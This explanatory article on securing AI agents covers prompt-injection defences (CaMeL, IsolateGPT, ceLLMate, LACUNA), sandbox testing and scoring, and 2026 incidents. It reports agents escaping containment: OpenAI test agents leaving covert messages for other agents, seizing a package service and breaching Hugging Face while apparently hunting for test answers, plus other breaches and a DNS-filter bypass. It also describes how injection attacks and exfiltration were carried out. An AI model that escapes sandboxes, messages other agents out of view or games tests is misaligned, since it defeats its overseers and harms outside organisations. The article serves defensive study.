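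An attacker can still influence the result in smaller ways. The notes might name the wrong contract, and the policy permits the email if Dana is allowed to read that contract too. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of an `if` statement runs, so CaMeL doesn't provide full noninterference.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before any of it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and uses a standard verification tool to check rules about their order. One rule is that the program must get a security team's approval before it disconnects a computer. If some path through the program breaks the rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs.

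### How well CaMeL works

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel), with malicious instructions planted in the results of tool calls. In the revised version of the 2025 CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They switched off CaMeL's policy functions, so the results reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

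| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The researchers built this version of the benchmark themselves, and one of them helped create CaMeL. The average improvement comes almost entirely from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large trial. For the newest models, the main argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

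How much CaMeL reduces task completion is less clear. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo with adapted code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

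That is far below the 77% its developers reported, and the choice of planner may explain much of the gap. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing that output, so it needs a precise description of the format and strong programming skills. In the developers' own results, CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Running CaMeL without policies is also riskier than the table suggests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in one category of attacks, 138 of 141 succeeded with the policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In another test, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, which again gave the file's author control of the agent. The planner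 had done what the user asked, so only a policy could have stopped the resulting calls.

Planning once at least uses relatively few extra tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the method to agents that operate a graphical interface, the token overhead was 1.88×. The overhead was 29.6× for Fides, a similar defence that calls the planner again at every step with the full history.

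### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent, summarise it, and have a notification agent send the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

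The coordinator's planner never read the planted text, but its program inserted the summary into the message to the notification agent. That agent treats any message from the coordinator as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker. Every successful attack on CaMeL in the table happened this way.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner may read, and data, which only its interpreter may handle. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. In the same tests, no attacks succeeded, and on AssetOpsBench the success rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

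### Three other places to check

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app that an assistant uses its own copy of the model in its own environment. A central hub passes requests between the apps and asks the user for permission before one app can use another or receive its data. In one demonstration, a malicious taxi app told a model it shared with a competitor to add $10 to every fare from that competitor. With IsolateGPT, the instruction had no effect because it reached only the malicious app's own model.

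The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks on GPT-4, of which 20.2% succeeded without isolation, while with isolation 7.6% got as far as a permission request to the user, always with a warning. If people approved 93% of these requests, as they do in Claude Code, about 7.1% of the attacks would succeed, though the warnings should make people more careful. IsolateGPT also requires the user to review irreversible actions, even between apps that the user has permanently allowed to cooperate.

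A browser agent needs a different kind of check because its tools are clicks and keystrokes. The same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Blocking one route to a page doesn't help much. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent blocked from opening the website Hacker News directly reached it by clicking a search engine result.

Their system, ceLLMate, checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites, since a click can place an order only by causing such a request. Each website publishes a list that translates its requests into named actions:

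| Request to Amazon | Action | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html` | view the cart | allow |
| `POST /checkout/…/place-order` | place an order | allow if the total is at most $50 |

In ceLLMate, a language model chooses the rules from a ready-made set, using only the user's request and the rules' descriptions, and the user confirms them. To test enforcement, the researchers wrote scripts for 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key. The scripts acted as a completely hijacked agent would, so the result didn't depend on whether a model would resist the attacks. ceLLMate blocked all 12, but the rules for the task already prohibited all of them. ceLLMate can't stop an agent from putting confidential text into a comment it is allowed to post, and it ignores some of the live connections that websites use for updates.

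*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the code that a model writes before any of it runs. The model writes its actions in the Scala language, and the compiler checks them against the surrounding program. A tool can require a capability, so code that tries to use the network without one doesn't compile. Because the compiler checks each piece of code as a whole, it would reject code that sends an email and then uses a variable that doesn't exist, whereas an ordinary Python script with the same mistake would send the email before failing.

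When the researchers adapted AgentDojo to LACUNA, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded across two models. An attacker can still misuse any capability that the task needs. Code can also bypass the checks by starting an outside program, unless the developer turns on a safe mode that forbids this. Having to write correct Scala also makes some tasks harder. On a customer-service benchmark, LACUNA solved 76.0% of tasks with a DeepSeek model, while ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

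| Design | What it checks | Who made the security tests | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | each tool call, with the origin of its arguments | some of CaMeL's developers also created AgentDojo | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed on AssetOpsBench |
| IsolateGPT | each exchange between apps | other researchers wrote 1,054 of the attacks, its developers 544 | under 30% extra time for about three-quarters of requests |
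| ceLLMate | each web request | its developers, using attack goals from a public benchmark | pages took 7.25% to 15% longer |
| LACUNA | each piece of code before it runs | its developers adapted AgentDojo | the compiler rejected 8.6% of code in research tasks and 22.4% in retail tasks |

These designs were tested in different ways, so the results don't show which is most secure. Rashidi finds the same problem across the field, where researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on a shared benchmark.

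### Undoing what an agent did

If checks let a harmful action through, the next best option is to reverse it. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into transactions, as a database does, so that all the actions in a group take effect or none do. In its designers' tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback succeeded. Another system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which cuts the time to save or restore a state to a few milliseconds.

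Like snapshots, these systems don't undo effects on outside services. Each service has to provide its own way to reverse an action. A database may let the harness make several changes and commit them only after a check, but other users may have to wait for the locked records until then. A document store may keep deleted files for 30 days. A payment service may offer refunds, which are new transactions and leave the original on record. No service can undo an email that the recipient has already read.

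For actions like these, a delay is more useful than a rollback. The firm's agent could save emails as drafts, or the harness could hold them for ten minutes so that a lawyer can cancel them. The harness can also run the reversible steps first. If the agent has to update a client's record, file a contract and email a copy, the harness can send the email last, so that if an earlier step fails, there is nothing to correct outside the firm.

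### Who writes the policy

All these controls need someone to decide what the agent may do. In LACUNA, the developer chooses which capabilities each piece of code can use. CaMeL needs someone to write its policy functions. ceLLMate relies on website owners, administrators or trusted volunteers to describe each site's actions and write the rules. Meng and colleagues listed GitLab's actions by hand, in 51 entries. If a list omits an action, ceLLMate gives it no more protection than an ordinary browser would, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

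Choosing from existing rules is easier for a model than writing new ones. On the researchers' own benchmark of 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, three models chose exactly the right rules more than 94% of the time in each category. Among the mistakes, one model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, and others granted permissions that the task didn't need. The models were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit, which they got right in 81% to 97% of the shopping tasks. The user is supposed to catch such errors when confirming the rules, but an unneeded permission causes no visible failure.

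According to Rashidi, every enforcement system in his survey assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in the policy itself. He also cites a study in which agents took harmless actions outside their instructions in up to 17.1% of cases. A policy broad enough for many tasks would allow most such actions.

### Between approval and execution

Even a correct decision can be out of date by the time the service acts on it. Suppose ceLLMate checks a shopping cart with a total of $45, and the agent changes a quantity just before it places the order. If the page still shows the old total, the rule approves an order that is really for $90. This is the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem that undermined Janus, except that the data now changes on a web page or a distant server. Meng and colleagues reduce the risk by slowing the agent down, so that each action can take effect before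 the next. They acknowledge that a complete solution requires support on the website, such as disabling the checkout button until the total is correct.

Human approval can take much longer, which leaves more time for something to change. If a lawyer approves sending `contract-17.pdf` and the agent then replaces the file, the client receives a document that nobody approved. The harness can prevent this by saving a copy of the file and the exact arguments when it requests approval, and sending only those. For a record on an outside server, the harness can save the version number the lawyer saw and ask the server to make the change only if the number is still the same. Many web services support such conditional requests. When a service doesn't, the harness can check the record again just before the call, which leaves less time for the record to change but doesn't rule it out.

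## How are agent sandboxes tested, and what have failures shown?

An operator who has chosen a sandbox and written a policy still has to find out whether they work. The available evidence comes in several forms:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the code follows its specification for every possible input | anything outside the specification, such as timing, and permissions that the operator grants by mistake |
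| Code review | flaws in the code that somebody reads | flaws in code too large to read, such as a mainstream kernel |
| Attack test | whether a particular attack works on a running system | attacks that nobody tried |
| Incident report | failures that nobody thought to test for | failures that nobody noticed, and facts the company leaves out |

As Anderson noted in 1972, a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown, whereas a single success proves that it has a hole.

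### How researchers have supported their claims

Maass and colleagues examined the evidence for nearly 70 sandboxes in *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*. In six papers, researchers proved that a mechanism correctly enforced a fixed policy, but they never tried to prove that a mechanism could enforce any policy a user might write. Researchers relied most often on case studies, such as showing that a sandbox stopped known attacks on a few vulnerable programs they had collected. In 29 papers, they used only one experimental method and supported their other security claims with arguments. Maass and colleagues write that many of these arguments amount to "Our sandbox is secure because the design is secure".

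Other researchers often couldn't check the experiments either:

| Type of claim | Experiments that used non-public data | Correlation between year and quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 15 of 62 | 0.30 |
| Security | 22 of 42 | −0.02 |
| Works on new kinds of program | 24 of 31 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the evidence improved steadily, and 0 would mean no trend. Only the correlation for performance is statistically significant. Over ten years, researchers got better at showing that their sandboxes were fast, but not that they were secure. Speed is easier to measure, and papers with stronger evidence didn't attract more citations, so researchers had little incentive to improve their evidence. The reviewers categorized the papers by judgement and didn't measure how often they agreed, but a few different judgements would not change a pattern this clear.

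Maass and colleagues recommend structured arguments, such as the assurance cases that engineers write for aircraft. The author breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the law firm's document converter, part of one might look like this:

```
The converter can't pass a contract to its vendor
    it can't open a network connection      test: a connection to our own server fails
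    it can't write a file the vendor reads  test: writes outside /scratch/job-42 fails
    it can't signal through timing          no evidence
```

The last line is the reason to use this format. In ordinary prose, the author could have left timing out without a reader noticing.

Recent work on agents is more open. Several designs for controlling tool calls started from public benchmarks, and some testers now publish their scripts. But Rashidi's survey found that researchers still rarely test different approaches on the same benchmark.

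### Testing a sandbox while it runs

An operator can check a sandbox without knowing how to break one. The basic method is to attempt everything the policy forbids and confirm that it fails. Suppose the developer with the invoicing project has written a profile that hides her home directory and blocks the network. She could run these tests as ordinary commands inside the sandbox:

| Test | Result inside the sandbox | Control |
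|---|---|---|
| Read a planted file in her home directory | refused | she can read it from her own terminal |
| Write to `.git/hooks` | refused | a write to `invoice.py` succeeds |
| Connect to a small server she controls | refused, and the server logs nothing | a connection from her own terminal appears in the log |
| Print a fake key from her environment variables | nothing to print | the key appears in her own terminal |
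| Start the agent on a machine where the sandbox can't run | the job stops | the job runs on a normal machine |

Controls matter in sandbox tests because an operation can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. If the tester's server is down, every connection to it fails, including those the sandbox would have allowed. The server's log is also better evidence than an error message inside the sandbox, since a program can report a failure even though some of the data has already left.

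The planted file should contain a unique string. She can search for it in the agent's output, the project folder and the server's log. If the string turns up in any of them, something read the file, even if she doesn't yet know what.

Checking the settings file can't replace these tests. Apache Magpie, an open-source project whose tool inspects coding agents' configuration, warns that enforcement must be checked separately at run time. Settings can also interact unexpectedly. GitLab advises customers to run a test job that prints evidence of how the rules apply, because people easily misjudge whether a project's allowlist is in force or whether a forbidden address overrides a recommended one.

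Some small projects build such tests into the product. OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* describes an agent that tries several forbidden operations just after its sandbox starts, because a kernel bug or a wrong setting can make a sandbox fail silently. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* lists 18 pass-or-fail checks on the running Claude process, followed by ten attempts to break out if all 18 pass. Any failure makes the command return an error, so a team can run it automatically after every change to catch a sandbox that has failed and left the agent running without the intended restrictions.

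A passing test covers only the operations on its list. The developer above would learn that her policy is in force, but not whether the kernel enforcing it has an undiscovered flaw.

### A score for each layer

Products described as sandboxes differ too much for buyers to compare them easily. *Agent sandbox taxonomy*, a proposal published in March 2026 and still under community review, gives each product separate scores for seven layers: computation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The main score measures how hard a limit is to bypass.

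| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing enforces the limit | a command that runs with all the user's rights |
| 1 | the process can ignore it | environment variables that ask programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | software enforces it, but an operator can change it | an egress proxy with an allowlist |
| 3 | the kernel enforces it, and the process can't undo it | Landlock or seccomp |
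| 4 | the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | a virtual machine with no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precise the control is. The proposal also sets rules for when a product counts as protected against a threat. For data theft, for example, its files, network and credentials must all score at least 2, so a product with an excellent virtual machine but no network limits doesn't qualify.

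TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, welcomes the proposal but points out that nearly all the scores for its 26 products come from documentation, not tests. The project does supply a program for checking a real sandbox. The article also finds that no layer covers what happens after the sandbox fails, such as shutting down the agent and replacing its keys. It adds that the logging layer measures whether records exist, not how soon a person acts on them. An operator can measure that delay by having a test agent touch a planted key and timing how long someone takes to stop it.

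The scores also depend on one another. Landlock's 3 for files is valid only while the kernel works correctly, so one kernel flaw can invalidate several good scores at once. For combined products, the proposal recommends taking the highest score at each layer, which can overstate the protection if both products rely on the same kernel.

### Two sandboxes, one inside the other

Red Hat tested a combination of this kind in July 2026 and published the results and scripts in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. The combination paired Red Hat's version of Kata Containers, which gives each container a virtual machine, with NVIDIA's OpenShell, which filters network traffic and restricts the agent with Landlock and seccomp. Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three set-ups and tried two attacks on each.

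The first attack tried to send the agent's environment variables to a server that logged everything it received. Red Hat assumed a prompt injection had already succeeded and ran the command directly, so the result didn't depend on the model's resistance to injection.

The second used a known flaw in the Linux kernel that lets one container alter data that others use. Red Hat put a marker file in the container image, ran the attack, and then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine. If the marker had changed there too, the attack had crossed the boundary. Red Hat cleared the machine's cached data between runs so that one couldn't affect the next.

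| Set-up | Sending out secrets | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kata only | succeeded | blocked |
| OpenShell only | blocked | succeeded |
| OpenShell inside Kata | blocked | blocked |

Kata does not filter outgoing traffic, so it did not block the request, which was ordinary traffic. OpenShell's proxy blocked it because the policy allowed only the address of the language model. In the kernel test, all of OpenShell's protections were active, but they rely on the Linux kernel, and the attack exploited a flaw in it. That flaw had been in Linux, undiscovered, for about nine years.

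Red Hat sells one of the products and chose two attacks, each suited to a different product. The results are good evidence that a kernel boundary and a network filter protect against different threats. But neither attack targeted the virtual machine's own boundary or the proxy itself, so the results don't show how well either would withstand a direct attack.

Two other evaluations tested whether capable models could escape their sandboxes. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in 18 container scenarios. Its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, sometimes escaped in harder scenarios, and never escaped in the hardest. In the later Trail of Bits test, the model that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine did not escape from Firecracker in the time it had, according to a passage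 a reader quoted below Schneier's post.

### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI tried to isolate each run by giving it its own container with no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through a service inside OpenAI's research network that fetched packages from outside. Some other jobs could read web pages through a controlled cache.

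| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | left the first message for other agents in the package service | – |
| 26 May | first reached the internet through the service | around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | gained administrator rights over the service | a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
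| 4–6 July | overloaded the service until it failed | responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and withdrew a shared credential |
| 7–8 July | reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | broke into parts of Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | a new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it stopped the tests |

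On 9 July, the container's network limits blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but agents got out through the permitted service by exploiting flaws that its developer didn't know about. GitLab describes the general risk that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist also gets that service's connections. OpenAI's package service needed internet access to do its work, so it was a broker with more access than the agents it served. An operator can avoid this by filling a package store in advance, cutting its outside connection, and making it read-only. A read-only store would also have stopped the agents from leaving messages there, which is one of the storage channels that Lampson described in 1973.

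Monitoring failed more slowly, over the eight weeks between the first internet access and the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Tools raised alerts, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what they meant. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents even while the service was being rebuilt. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

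Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the decisions made in May and June, when OpenAI could most easily have prevented the attack.

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then made several lasting changes:

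- It requires untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines.
- It removed the package service from that research environment.
- It put separate network limits on the sandbox and on the cluster around it, so that one failure doesn't open both.
- It uses its own models to test the boundary regularly.
- It extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions to more of its training and tests.

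Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for, and the monitoring has yet to be tested on an unexpected incident.

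### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A connection test before each run, like the developer's, is the obvious defence against this kind of mistake. Green considers these incidents similar to OpenAI's. He also mentions that Google coaxed its Gemini model into mild attacks on some websites.

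OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, two months after it began tightening its network. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past the DNS filtering and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool use by its most capable models until it could add safeguards. Operators often forget DNS lookups because they don't think of them as connections. A test that tries only web addresses would miss this gap.

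### Bad sandboxes or better attackers?

Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. OpenAI's report supports part of his argument. Many jobs shared one credential for the package service, and responders let a test continue after an alert. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Security engineers knew how to avoid all of these mistakes long before AI agents existed.

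CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* says that none of the company's own attacking agents has ever left its sandbox, which has seven independent layers of control. CrowdStrike sells security products, so this is a vendor's claim about its own work. The company also advised OpenAI after the incident.

Poor construction was only part of the problem. The agents found several flaws in the package service that nobody had reported, so patching could not have fixed them. They regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI concludes that defenders should expect models to find new flaws, share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. A company with an ordinary package service and diligent patching would probably also have failed to contain these agents, though it might have noticed sooner.

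OpenAI also blames the models' training. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports the company's view that alignment failed as much as security did. The agents were looking for the test's answers. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and harness that customers use cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Removing impossible tasks and giving agents clearer instructions would therefore make them much less likely to attack a sandbox. But an operator can't always tell which tasks are impossible, and even a rate a hundred times lower can produce attacks over many runs.

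The causes were mostly old mistakes, but those mistakes are now more dangerous. Until recently, a company could run its own test programs behind a mediocre boundary because those programs weren't trying to escape. A capable agent whose task is blocked may spend hours looking for a way out, so its operator needs the kind of boundary that cloud companies build for code from hostile strangers. Even that may not be enough. Firecracker was designed to that standard and contained the agent in the Trail of Bits test, but the agent froze the machine, and one test with a time limit can't show whether Firecracker would contain a stronger model.
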